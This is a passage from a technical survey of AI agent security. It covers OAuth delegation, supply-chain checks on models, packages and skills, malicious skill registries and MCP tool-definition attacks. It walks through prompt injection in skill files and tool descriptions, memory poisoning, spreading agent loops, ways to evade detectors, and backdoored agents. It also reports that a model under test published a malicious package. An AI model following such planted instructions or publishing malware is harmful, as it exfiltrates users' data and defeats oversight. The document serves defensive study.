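  "sub": "invoice-checker",
  "act": { "sub": "procurement-agent" }
}
```

The archive can verify that the company's server signed this token, that it is meant for the archive and has not expired, and that it covers the contract B wants. If the server bound the token to B's key, the archive can also confirm that B is presenting it. The inner entry records A's part for investigators, but under the token exchange standard, services must ignore earlier actors when they decide on access.

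The archive can't verify that the employee wanted an invoice checked, or that A described the job to B accurately. It also can't confirm that B's authority is narrower than A's was, because it never receives A's token, so it relies on the authorisation server for that.

In practice the chain can break in several places. The simplest failure is that B uses its own standing access to the archive instead. The archive can then identify only B as the requester, and B's permissions have to be broad enough for every employee it might serve. The OpenID Foundation describes a longer version, in which a person's request goes through a personal agent and a specialist agent to an outside company's agent, and the last service may receive only a request from "Agent D".

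A might also pass its own token to B. This keeps the employee's name but removes the limits on B, so B could pay the supplier and the log would attribute the payment to A.

Authority is also harder to prove across company boundaries. Parecki and colleagues forbid anyone to reuse a grant issued to one vendor at a second vendor. This is sensible, because the first vendor could otherwise use the employee's authority wherever it liked. The second vendor needs a new grant from an identity provider it accepts, or some other mechanism. Without either, it may know only that the first vendor called. South notes a similar gap behind MCP servers, which often use custom arrangements to log in to the platforms they connect to.

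Central token exchange also adds a delay at every step. South describes an alternative in two token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, whose holder can add restrictions without contacting the issuer. The cryptography lets later holders tighten the limits but not remove them, so the archive could check for itself that authority had only shrunk. However, withdrawing access is harder because nobody may know how many restricted copies exist, a problem South calls largely unsolved. Holding such a token is also enough to prove authority, so the token alone may not reveal which agent is using it.

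A company needs a record of each handover of authority, whichever format it picks. The six agencies would prohibit agents from starting unapproved delegations that lack an expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants. The OpenID Foundation recommends logging who issued each permission, which agent received it, who originally asked, and what authority the exchange removed.

### When the user has gone, or was never there

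A ten-minute token suits a payment that an employee is waiting for. South contrasts this with an agent that onboards a new employee over days or weeks, ordering equipment, creating accounts and enrolling the person in benefits. A token tied to the manager's login session would expire long before the work was done. South proposes giving the agent a durable identity, separate from the manager's, so it can authenticate by itself throughout.

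The agent can still use short-lived tokens if it requests a new one for each step. Besides limiting theft, this lets the server check each time whether the manager still works there and still has the right to delegate the task, which it would not do with a single three-week token.

Some steps, such as a signing bonus above the usual limit, will need fresh approval. Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard, lets the agent ask for it while the approver is elsewhere. The authorisation server sends a prompt to the approver's phone, the agent continues with other work, and the server grants the authority if the approver agrees. South likes that the agent can attach a message explaining the request. I would be more careful, because a hijacked agent can write a reassuring message. The prompt should show the payee and the amount from the structured request.

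Other agents have no user behind them. An agent that matches invoices to deliveries each night works for the company, and its token would have the agent itself as the subject. No user's permissions can limit what this agent may do, so its own permissions have to be narrow enough on their own.

South also expects some agents to switch between working independently and working for a user. If the payment system refuses a request made under the employee's authority, such an agent might try again under its own, and the protection from intersecting permissions would be lost. The rules outside the agent should determine which authority applies to a task before the task begins.

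### Agents that serve a group

OAuth assumes that one person grants access to one program, but an agent in a team's chat channel serves many people. South gives the example of a chief financial officer who has an agent answer questions in such a channel. The agent can read salary data because the officer can. When somebody asks about the budget, it may post salaries to people who have no right to see them.

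The OpenID Foundation asks whose permissions should apply when such an agent serves twelve people with different levels of access. It mentions the union and the intersection of their permissions as possible policies, and notes that current frameworks can't represent either. The union would let the most junior member use the most senior member's access. The intersection is safe but can make the agent nearly useless, since adding one contractor to the channel limits everyone's answers to what the contractor may see.

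An agent should probably apply different permission rules to reading and acting. When it posts an answer to a shared channel, it should draw only on material that every member may read. When it makes a payment, it should use the permissions of the person who requested it. This doesn't resolve every case, since someone who joins the channel later can read old answers based on material they may not be allowed to see.

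### From a vague instruction to a narrow permission

All of these mechanisms assume that somebody can write down what the agent may do. A person who clicks "pay this invoice" grants fairly exact authority, but people also give agents instructions in ordinary language, or forward a long email thread and ask the agent to deal with it. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget to get more clicks. The agent may turn that into hundreds of changes within seconds, too many for anyone to sensibly approve one by one.

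For cases like this, South suggests limits set in advance, such as a maximum budget and a list of approved targets. For everyday requests, an AI model could translate the instruction into a formal policy, which ordinary software then enforces. South claims that this keeps the agent within bounds even if it misreads the user, but that is true only if the translation was right. A user who approves "help me with the report, but don't access confidential data" has not checked which folders the model classed as confidential.

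The translation would be safer if the system produced the policy before the agent read any outside material, so that a poisoned document could not influence it, and showed the user the resulting limits instead of the original sentence. Google's Agent Payments Protocol does something similar for purchases. The user signs a record of the general instruction and later signs a second record for the particular purchase. If the user has authorised the purchase in advance, the agent may produce the second record itself, but only when the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the first.

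Exact conditions are hard to write. Suppose an employee tells an agent to renew a supplier's contract if the price has not gone up. The system could look up last year's price and make it the ceiling for the renewal. But if the supplier keeps the price the same and adds a delivery charge, or shortens the contract from twelve months to ten, the instruction doesn't settle whether the agent may sign. Someone has to choose an interpretation, and a token can only enforce that choice.

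## How can the models, packages and skills an agent is built from be verified?

A token can limit the procurement agent to one payment to one supplier, but it has no effect on the code that makes the payment. If the company built the agent with a tampered library, the library could copy every invoice to a stranger while the payment system still received a genuine certificate and a properly delegated token. Somebody therefore has to check the agent's components, and an agent has more kinds of components than an ordinary program.

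### What an agent is assembled from

The agent's model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. Framework code runs the model in a loop. That code relies on packages, ready-made software that developers download from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). The company writes the standing instructions, or prompts, and may also install skills. A skill is a folder containing plain-language instructions for a task, in a file called SKILL.md, and often some scripts.

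| Part | When the agent gets it | What the company can check before release |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Before release, or never if a supplier runs the model | The file itself, or only the supplier's version name |
| Framework code and packages | Mostly before release, but an agent can install more | The versions it built in |
| Prompts | Before release or at start-up | The text |
| Skills | Whenever somebody installs one | The installed copy, but no later update |
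| Retrieved documents, web pages and notes | During the task | Almost nothing |

*SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of an agent that books business travel. The agent searches the web for hotels near a conference in Berlin and finds a blog post that promises a corporate discount. To get the discount, it downloads and runs a Python library that the post recommends. A check before release could not have covered the library, because nobody knew then that the agent would download it.

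The company could check the library again at download, as zero trust would suggest. That doesn't work for the blog post, because there is no approved version to compare it with.

### What the established checks prove

Suppose the company wants to add a package called invoice-tools to the procurement agent.

The simplest check is to compare hashes. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one letter of the file changes the number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same number. If the company records the hash of the version it reviewed and compares it with the hash of the file at every installation, it can tell whether the file has changed. This works for both model weights and written instructions. But a malicious file that passed the review will also match its recorded hash, so the company still depends on the review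 to catch it.

A digital signature shows who published the file. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder approved exactly this file, though this is no evidence that the publisher is honest. The company has to know whose key it is, and anyone who steals the private key can sign anything with it. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, reduces this risk by using short-lived certificates tied to a login. It also keeps a public log of signatures, where publishers can look for any they didn't make.

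It also doesn't establish how the publisher made the file. An attacker who controls a developer's build machine can add code that appears nowhere in the public source, and the developer may then sign the result. Build provenance, a record of how a file was built, addresses this. The in-toto framework provides a format for signed statements about how a file was produced, each tied to the file's hash. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) sets out what a statement about a build should contain, including the source code and the build system. At SLSA's build level 1, the record only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own scripts, which makes the record much harder to forge. The company can then refuse any copy of invoice-tools that a named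 service didn't build from a named repository. Provenance doesn't protect against harmful code in the repository itself, because the record of the build will still be accurate.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists what is inside a product, including the packages that its packages depend on. When a flaw in a library becomes public, a company can search its SBOMs to find which agents contain that library. SBOMs are often incomplete. *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 50 open-source SBOMs in which two fifths lacked version information and none met the minimum contents set by a US agency.

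These checks work less well for models than for packages. A company can hash a file of weights, but it can't tell what the model learned by reading them. Yang, Yang and colleagues cite work on backdoored agents that performed their normal tasks well and misbehaved only when they encountered a trigger. The weights of such an agent could have a correct hash, a valid signature and complete provenance.

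### Binding the list of parts to what the agent does

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list of software components to include models, prompt versions, tool connections and the indexes an agent searches. A longer list leads to more alarms, many about flaws that an attacker couldn't exploit. A supplier can respond to these with a machine-readable notice in the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) format, which states whether a known flaw affects a product. Suppliers can include VEX notices in security advisories that use the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a standard format.

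Radanliev and colleagues propose generating these notices from evidence collected while the agent runs. Their system marks a flaw as exploitable only if the vulnerable part is on the list, the agent used it during a monitored run, and the company's policies would not prevent the attack. In their example, a library that makes web requests has a flaw. The notice reads "not affected" if network rules block all outgoing connections, and "affected" if the agent's tools are active and the monitor records outgoing requests. The system signs each notice and links it to hashes of the model, prompts and software image, so that others can repeat the run and compare the result.

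The test covered about 10,000 component entries, some from public software images and some from artificial ones. Compared with only matching the component list against databases of known flaws, the system raised precision (the share of alarms that were correct) from 0.71 to 0.96, recall (the share of exploitable flaws found) from 0.88 to 0.92, and F1, which combines the two, from 0.78 to 0.93. False alarms fell by 37% in medium-sized systems and 42% in large ones, and 31% of flaws in AI-specific parts got a different verdict.

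These figures are hard to reconcile. For every 100 exploitable flaws, the baseline's precision and recall imply about 36 false alarms and the new system's imply about four, which would be a fall of nearly 90%. A fall of around 40% would leave precision near 0.8. The figures may come from different workloads, but they only weakly support any exact claim about accuracy, especially as Radanliev and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent set of correct answers.

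It is also risky to dismiss an alarm because the agent didn't use the affected part in testing. An agent chooses its actions as it works, so it may use that part later. Radanliev and colleagues accept that their method can miss attack paths that a run didn't trigger. A blocked network connection is a much better reason to dismiss an alarm, because the block holds whatever the agent chooses. It would be sensible to dismiss alarms for that reason, but only postpone those about parts the agent hasn't used yet.

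VEX notices also deal only with known flaws that already have an identifier. A malicious package that somebody published this morning has none.

### Malicious packages and skills in practice

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported on postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Fifteen versions had worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. According to Koi, the package was downloaded about 1,500 times a week. A signature would not have caught the change, because the same developer published the good versions and the bad one. A company that had pinned a reviewed version by its hash would have stayed on the clean code until somebody approved the update. Requiring provenance from Postmark's own repository would have kept the package out, since Postmark hadn't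 published it.

AI models can also publish malicious packages. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that a model under test had published one that ran on 15 real systems.

ClawHub is the public skill registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In February 2026 Koi reported a campaign there that it named ClawHavoc. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) says that Koi audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, a count Koi later raised to 824 as the registry grew. Some of the malicious skills tricked users into running an installer that stole their data, and others gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

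Hashes and signatures would have done little on their own against ClawHavoc, because the attackers published their own skills and nobody altered the files afterwards. A malware scanner might recognise a harmful program inside the skill's folder, but not one that the reader downloads from elsewhere by following the skill's instructions. The most dependable check against such downloads is on the machine where the agent runs, which could block the installation of any program that isn't on an approved list.

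The older checks would have worked much better against a presentation-making skill that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They found it in a January 2026 snapshot of public registries. Somebody had copied a legitimate 484-line skill and added three lines telling the agent to run a "backup" script, which silently uploaded the user's files to an outside server. Few people would notice the three extra lines, but the copy's hash would not have matched the original's, and the copier could not have produced the original author's signature. The study counted skills, not installations, so the number of victims is unknown.

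Liu and colleagues also traced 85 malicious skills to one publisher, who impersonated 85 brands across 15 industries. The skills shared 26 identical lines. They included an assurance that users' credentials would not be sent anywhere, but installed a script from the attacker's server. Registries would have exposed the whole set if they had verified signatures against the real companies or simply searched for repeated text. When Koc and colleagues described ClawHub's checks in 2026, its signing step was still only a proposal.

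### How many public skills are malicious?

Liu and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to count malicious skills. They collected 98,380 skills from two community registries and searched for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model to read the plain-language instructions. The search found 4,287 candidates. They ran each one in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds at a time, with fake passwords as bait, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed those 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills collected.

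The true number could be higher. The researchers rechecked a sample of 413 rejected candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed, which would mean about 80 more among all rejected candidates. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired within the time limit. If all of those were attacks, the total would be in the thousands, but an unfired trigger is weak evidence of malice.

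It could also be lower. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, reviewed the same 157 skills and confirmed only 95 as malicious. They judged 34 benign and placed the other 28 in between, either because the intent was unclear or because the skill was dangerous but not designed to harm its user. Liu and colleagues note that the registries removed all 157 after their report, but this is only modest confirmation, since a registry has little reason to defend a skill that researchers have called malware. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a later collection for testing detectors, includes the 157 as malicious examples, so the disputed labels have spread.

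Koc and colleagues, from the OpenClaw Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA, analysed a snapshot of 67,453 skills in the ClawHub registry from 31 May 2026. The registry's own automated review judged 206 skills (0.3%) malicious and 37.8% suspicious. A language model made nearly all of these judgments, so the figures are not reliable counts.

The snapshot is more useful for comparing scanners. ClawHub used three: VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus products; a set of fixed rules that look for risky code; and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that also assesses a skill's instructions. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, only 468 were flagged by all three. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that the registry judged malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 14, but 50 were not flagged by any scanner.

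Koc and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in what the scanners inspect. Antivirus products look for harmful code, while SkillSpector looks for excessive authority and undisclosed behaviour. This explanation is plausible and a good reason not to rely on one scanner alone. But without human-checked labels, the comparison can't show how often any scanner was right.

### Harmful instructions in plain language

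Scanning only a skill's code misses much of the danger. Liu and colleagues identified 632 flaws and attack techniques in their 157 skills, of which 84.2% were in SKILL.md and 8.5% were in scripts and other executable code.

One of these skills, for sending email, instructed agents to blind-copy an attacker's address on messages without asking the user's permission or mentioning it in conversation. The effect was close to that of postmark-mcp, but the attacker only had to write a few English sentences. A person reading the file would probably object, but an agent may comply because it uses the file as instructions to follow.

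Yang, Ying and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven collections. Two of the detectors, skill-scanner and SkillSpector, can work with fixed rules alone or with a language model as well. On a collection whose attacks were mostly in natural language, the rules alone caught 7.5% and 11.8% of the malicious skills. With a model called Qwen3.6 added, the figures rose to 96.8% and 64.5%. The results across all seven collections included these:

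| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| skill-scanner, rules only | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |

Language models are clearly a large improvement, but an inconsistent one. On the skills from Liu and colleagues' study, another detector, AI-Infra-Guard, had an F1 score of 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with a different model. Detectors blocked harmless skills for sensitive operations that the skills needed. One such skill made phone calls and sent its own access key to the service that had issued it. Detectors also dismissed problems they had found in malicious skills, as AI-Infra-Guard did in 324 of its 412 misses.

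Even a detector with the best of these results would block mostly harmless skills in a real registry, because malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry holds 100,000 skills and 160 are malicious, roughly the rate that Liu and colleagues found. A detector with skill-vetter's scores would catch 149 of them and miss 11. It would also block about 6,300 harmless skills, so a reviewer would have to read about 43 blocked skills for each malicious one. The real burden may be lighter, because the benign skills in the test collections may look unusually suspicious. *SkillScreen* (2026) reports a similar problem with its own detector, which finds 99% of malicious skills and flags about 21% of harmless ones. If 1% of skills are malicious, only 4.5% of its alarms are correct, so *SkillScreen* recommends using the detector to choose which skills to examine further, not as an alarm.

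An attacker can also make malicious commands harder to detect by moving them out of a skill's instructions and into a separate script. In *SkillScreen*, rewording malicious instructions had little effect on the detector, but moving the commands to a script and making the instructions sound neutral reduced the share it caught from 99.8% to 87.0%. Checking the whole folder would help, but a model that reads a skill to judge it also reads whatever the attacker wrote, which may include text meant to influence its judgment.

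Signing a skill doesn't solve this problem, because harmful text can be signed as easily as harmless text. A skill can also be unsafe without a malicious publisher. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling a Roku television device, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer. It worked as promised, but it also accepted commands through the messaging service Telegram, without adequate disclosure or clear limits on who could send them. A signature would have correctly identified the publisher but not revealed this risk.

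Companies should still require signatures and scan skills with both rules and a model. They should also assume that some bad instructions will get through, and give an agent that uses a public skill no more access than the task needs. An email skill can't copy messages to a stranger if the mail system refuses unapproved recipients.

### Contamination that arrives during the task

Skills at least arrive as files that reviewers can hash and inspect. Yang, Yang and colleagues focus mainly on what an agent acquires as it works, which they divide into data and tools.

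Hidden instructions in a web page usually lose their effect when the session ends, but instructions saved in the agent's memory can influence later tasks. In one reported attack, outsiders with no direct access to an agent's memory planted false records in it by sending the agent ordinary-looking queries, and succeeded 76.8% of the time on average.

Attacks on tools can happen at three points:

- **Discovery:** the agent selects the wrong tool. Language models sometimes invent plausible package names, for example, and an attacker can register a malicious package under a name that models often invent.
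- **Implementation:** the agent selects the right tool but loads bad code, perhaps from another package that the tool installs.
- **Invocation:** the tool and its code are genuine, but the agent uses them with too much authority or with inputs that an attacker supplied.

This division is useful because it separates the attacks that established checks can stop from those they can't. Hashes and provenance work well at implementation, and a list of approved packages prevents many of the problems at discovery. None of these checks helps at invocation because, as Yang, Yang and colleagues note, a manipulated agent can do harm with a legitimate tool whose origin has been cryptographically verified.

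They claim that a harmful text can spread between agents in what they call a Viral Agent Loop. An agent reads the text, follows its instructions, and writes a copy somewhere other agents will read, such as a shared document or an email. Those agents then do the same. This can happen without any flaw in the software, because each agent uses only permissions it already has.

The evidence shows that this is possible, but not that it is likely. *SoK* reports no experiments of its own. Its main support is Morris II, an earlier demonstration in which researchers got an email agent to leak information and forward the harmful text. *SoK* refers readers to Appendix A for detailed proofs, but the appendix contains only a statement about using an AI model to edit the paper.

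Whether such a text spreads or dies out depends on how many agents read each copy and what share of them follow it, and *SoK* doesn't estimate either number. Suppose that 20 agents read each contaminated document, and that one in ten follows the text and writes a copy that 20 new agents will read. Two new copies then replace each document, so the contamination doubles every round. If only one agent in 40 follows the text, the contamination halves every round and soon disappears.

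To break the loop, Yang, Yang and colleagues propose labelling outside material as tainted and tracking the label through the agent's reasoning. If tainted material leads the agent to send an email or change shared code, the system would stop the action until someone approved it or cleaned the material. They acknowledge that a label can get lost when a model paraphrases a text, and they report no test of the proposal. A cruder rule, which needs no labels, is to bar any agent that reads material from outsiders from writing, without review, to places from which other agents take instructions. People would then have to review more of the agent's ordinary work.

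## How can an agent verify the tools it connects to?

A company can check a package before installing it, but many tools run on another organisation's server. The agent receives only a description of each tool and its output, and the server's operator can change either at any time.

Agents usually connect to such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 and later gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The current version, dated 28 July 2026, is the fifth. Anthropic reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits (*Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026).

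### What happens in a tool call

A tool call involves a host, a client and a server. The host is the application that runs the agent, such as a chat program or a coding tool. The client runs inside the host and manages the connection to the server, which offers the tools. The server may run on the same machine or belong to another company.

Suppose the procurement agent needs a supplier's payment terms. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a part of the current specification, the call goes like this:

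1. The client asks the server for its list of tools.
2. The server returns a definition of each tool, with its name, its description and the inputs it accepts. The definition may also give the format of the output and some annotations, such as a label that the tool only reads data.
3. The host adds the definitions to the text that the model reads.
4. The model picks a tool and writes the inputs, in this case `get_supplier` and a supplier number.
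5. The client sends the call to the server, which runs the tool.
6. The server returns a result. The host adds it to the model's text, and the model chooses its next step.

Text from the server can influence the model before it has chosen a tool as well as afterwards:

| Occasion | What the server supplies | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | Names, descriptions and notes on each input | The model, even if it never calls the tool |
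| Changed list | New definitions | The model |
| Result | Text, images, links or structured data | The model |
| Failed call | An error message, to help the model try again | The model |
| Sampling | A prompt for the host's model to answer | The model |
| Request for information | A message with a form or a web link | The user |

Sampling lets a server borrow the host's model. The July version deprecates it, but it will keep working for at least twelve months.

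The specification recommends several protections, but a client can omit them and still conform. A client should show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, and validate results before the model reads them. Clients must, however, treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so a "read-only" label from an unknown server does not justify skipping approval.

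### Six failures and their checks

| Failure | Main checks |
|---|---|
| A definition misleads the model | A person reads the whole definition before approving it |
| The operator changes a definition after approval | A pinned hash, and renewed approval |
| A look-alike replaces an approved tool | Signed definitions, and a register of approved servers |
| The tool's code changes behind the same definition | A reviewed copy in its own container |
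| An honest tool returns harmful text | Validation of results |
| A server passes the agent's token to another service | Tokens that only one service accepts |

### A token for one server only

Suppose an outside company runs the supplier database, and the agent sends it a token that the payment system would also accept. The company could use that token to pay itself. MCP prevents this with the audience field in OAuth tokens. The client must name the server it intends to use a token with whenever it requests one. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also requires each server to refuse any token that wasn't issued for it. This works only if the authorisation server, which issues the tokens, supports the feature, but the client must name the intended server even if it doesn't.

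An MCP server often has to call another service, but the specification forbids it to pass on the agent's token. The server must get a separate token for the second service, for example by token exchange. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban. Passing tokens on can bypass rate limits and monitoring, and the second service's log may attribute the request to the wrong party. Someone with a stolen token could also use the server to reach other people's data.

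A dishonest operator will ignore the ban and try the token wherever it might work, so the payment system has to check the token's audience itself rather than rely on the rules for MCP servers.

A different problem affects an MCP server that connects many clients to one outside service under a single fixed identity. After a user approves the connection once, the outside service may store the approval in a browser cookie. An attacker can then register a new client with the MCP server and send the user a link. When the user opens it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips its consent screen, and the attacker receives a code they can exchange for access. To prevent this, the MCP server must get the user's consent for each client before forwarding them to the outside service.

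MCP's developers added these protections gradually. They introduced the first authorisation framework in March 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025, March changelog). In June, they added a requirement to name the destination server, to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025, June changelog).

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol adds a defence against mix-up attacks on clients that use several authorisation servers. In a mix-up attack, someone who controls one of these servers gets the client to send it a login code issued by an honest server. Before the user logs in, the client now records which server it expects a reply from, and it must stop if the reply names a different one. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog also requires clients to keep separate credentials for each server. The protection is incomplete because servers are only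 advised to include their name in the reply. If the name is missing and the server never announced that it would include it, the client continues. The developers expect to make the name compulsory in a later version.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. Servers that run on the user's machine and exchange text directly with the client should instead take their credentials from the local environment, so the specification's token rules don't protect them. A server that uses authorisation can usually read the user's identity from the token. Schneider argues in *Why MCP security is different* that an MCP server can't tell which user made a request, which is true of servers without authorisation.

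### When a server asks the user for a secret

An MCP server sometimes needs information from the user in the middle of a call, and requests it through a process called elicitation. The server returns a request instead of a result. The client shows the request to the user, then repeats the call with the answer attached.

In form mode, the client displays a simple form and passes the answers to the server. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) forbids servers from using forms to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials, because the answers pass through the client and could end up in its logs or in the model's text. The server must request these in URL mode, in which the client opens a web page in the user's browser after the user agrees. The user enters the secret there, so neither the client nor the model receives it. The server stores the credential and must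 never send it to the client.

A malicious server can break this rule, and its form will look much like any other, so users should treat a form with a password field as a warning sign. A careful client could refuse to display one. In URL mode, a malicious server can send the user to a convincing fake page. The client must show which server sent the request and which domain the link leads to, and must not fetch the page in advance, but the user still has to recognise that the domain is wrong.

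### Pinning a definition

The model chooses tools by their descriptions, so whoever writes a description has some influence over the model. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in which a "Fact of the Day" tool led an agent to send out a user's entire WhatsApp history. The harmful instructions were in the tool's description, which the model reads and users generally don't see.

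A reviewer who reads a tool's whole definition may catch malicious instructions in it, but the server's operator can add them after the review. Servers should notify clients when their list of tools changes, but a dishonest operator can leave out the notice. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) points out that clients typically remember an approval by the tool's name and don't check the full definition again at each use.

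Pinning means storing a hash of the approved definition and refusing anything that doesn't match it. Suppose a reviewer approves this definition:

```
{
  "name": "get_supplier",
  "description": "Look up a supplier's payment terms.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "supplier_id": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["supplier_id"]
  }
}
```

The client first rewrites the definition in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no optional spaces, so that a change of layout doesn't change the hash. It then computes the hash and stores it with the server's address. Three weeks later, the server returns the same definition with one extra line under `properties`:

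```
"contract_text": { "type": "string" }
```

The tool has the same name and description as before, so it looks the same in a menu. But the model may now fill in the new field and send the supplier's contract to the server's operator. The client hashes the new definition, finds that it doesn't match, and records a refusal (the hashes here are invented and shortened):

```
tool:      get_supplier
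approved:  3f9a41d0...c27e
received:  b81d6e55...04f6
decision:  refuse and send to reviewer
```

The client has to make this comparison before the model reads the new definition. If it waits until the model calls the tool, the changed text may already have led the model to misuse a different tool.

The hash can't show whether the operator wanted to steal contracts or to add a useful feature, so a person has to decide. Every legitimate update also blocks the tool until somebody reviews it. Companies would do better to send these cases to a reviewer, with the changed lines marked, than to show every employee another approval prompt.

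The July version of MCP makes pinning a little easier. A server may show different tools to callers with different permissions, but it must not vary the list from one connection to the next. If two employees with the same permissions receive different definitions at the same time, the company has reason to investigate.

### Signatures and look-alike tools

A client can use a pin to detect that a definition has changed, but not to establish who wrote it. In the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), the provider signs each definition together with a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs. The client checks the signature, then compares the version and hash with its stored approval. It asks for approval again if the version is new or the content has changed under the old version number.

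Signatures are most useful against look-alike tools. Bhatt and colleagues describe an attacker who copies a document scanner's name, description and claimed provider. The client finds two entries that look the same and may discard the genuine one as a duplicate. With ETDI, the client could reject the copy because the attacker can't produce the real provider's signature. As with signed packages, the client has to know which public key belongs to the provider.

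Names are a poor way to tell tools apart. A tool's name only has to be unique within its server, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. MCP's developers recommend adding a server identifier to the tool's name, but not the name the server gives itself, because another server may use the same one. A label the company assigns is safer.

The company can keep these labels in a register of approved servers, along with each server's address, public key and approved hashes, and configure the client to reject everything else. An optional MCP extension, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes as stable, lets a company manage access to MCP servers through its identity provider. A public registry that accepts anyone's server provides much less assurance, as the malicious skills on ClawHub showed.

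People often install MCP servers without checking them. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) surveyed 127 installation guides for these servers and found that 73% told readers to run code directly from a GitHub address without verifying it.

Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that ETDI is feasible, but that is weak evidence of how well it would resist attacks. ETDI also requires tool providers to start signing their definitions, whereas a company can begin pinning without anyone's cooperation.

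### What pinning misses

A tool's code can change while its definition stays the same. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, a wallpaper tool that has already been approved begins to search the user's documents for financial terms and upload what it finds, while keeping its old name and version number. To detect such changes, they suggest that the signed definition include a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of its inputs and outputs. This would reveal a new input field, but it wouldn't expose the wallpaper tool, which could accept the same inputs and return the same pictures while it copies the documents.

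The developer of postmark-mcp could add the line that copied every email without changing the tool's definition, so pinning the definition, unlike pinning the package, would probably not have helped. A company could pin the package only because the package ran on the user's machine, where new code arrives as an update. Similarly, Schneider notes that a local server's description changes only when the user installs an update, while a remote operator can change one at will or on a timer.

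Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, extends pinning to the agent's whole set of tools. The agent's certificate contains a hash of that set, and a service refuses access if the agent's current tools produce a different hash. An agent that has acquired a web browser since its approval would lose access, even under the same name, until a person or organisation approved it again. The service also needs a trustworthy report of the agent's current tools. Zhou reports that the basic version of the check takes 97 microseconds and that the full system detected seven staged attacks with no false alarms. Seven attacks are a small sample, and Zhou staged them to test this design.

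Zhou hashes the source code of open-source tools. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so the code on a commercial provider's server can change while the hash stays the same. Even a hash of published source code doesn't prove that a remote server is running that code. To verify that, the company using the tool would need to run its own copy or obtain attestation from the machine that runs the server.

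A company can also limit what a tool's code can reach. *Security Best Practices* warns that local MCP servers run with the same privileges as the client, and recommends putting them in a sandbox with very little access to files and the network. The wallpaper tool would have nothing to copy in a container that held no documents. But containers wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, which sent its copies through the mail service it was supposed to use. For a remote server, the company can control only what data the agent sends.

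### Harmful results from honest tools

A web search tool returns pages that strangers wrote, and an email tool returns whatever has arrived in the inbox. This text can contain a prompt injection even when the tool's definition, signature and server are all genuine.

Validation works best on structured results. A tool's definition can include an output schema, which specifies the fields a result may contain, and the client can reject a result that doesn't fit. For example, `get_supplier` might return payment terms as a whole number of days and currency as one of five codes. Neither field can hold an instruction, but a free-text notes field could, because any sentence there would pass validation.

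Developers can easily undo this protection. A tool that returns structured data should also return the same data as plain text so that older clients can read it. If a client checks the structured version but gives the model the plain text, a malicious server can put a harmless number in the structured version and an instruction in the plain text. The client should build the text it gives the model from the fields it has checked.

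No schema can make a web page safe to read, so tight limits on the agent's access still matter when a task requires it to read free text from outsiders.

### How often do the attacks work?

Maloyan and Namiot tried to measure how much danger MCP itself adds. They ran 847 attack scenarios on three models, both with tools connected directly and with the same tools connected through MCP. Most of the scenarios came from two existing benchmarks for agents. Overall, the attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time with direct connections and 52.8% with MCP.

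| Attack | Direct connection | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved data | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Manipulated tool result | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| Attack that spreads from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% |

These increases range from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points, although Maloyan and Namiot's abstract gives the range as 23–41%.

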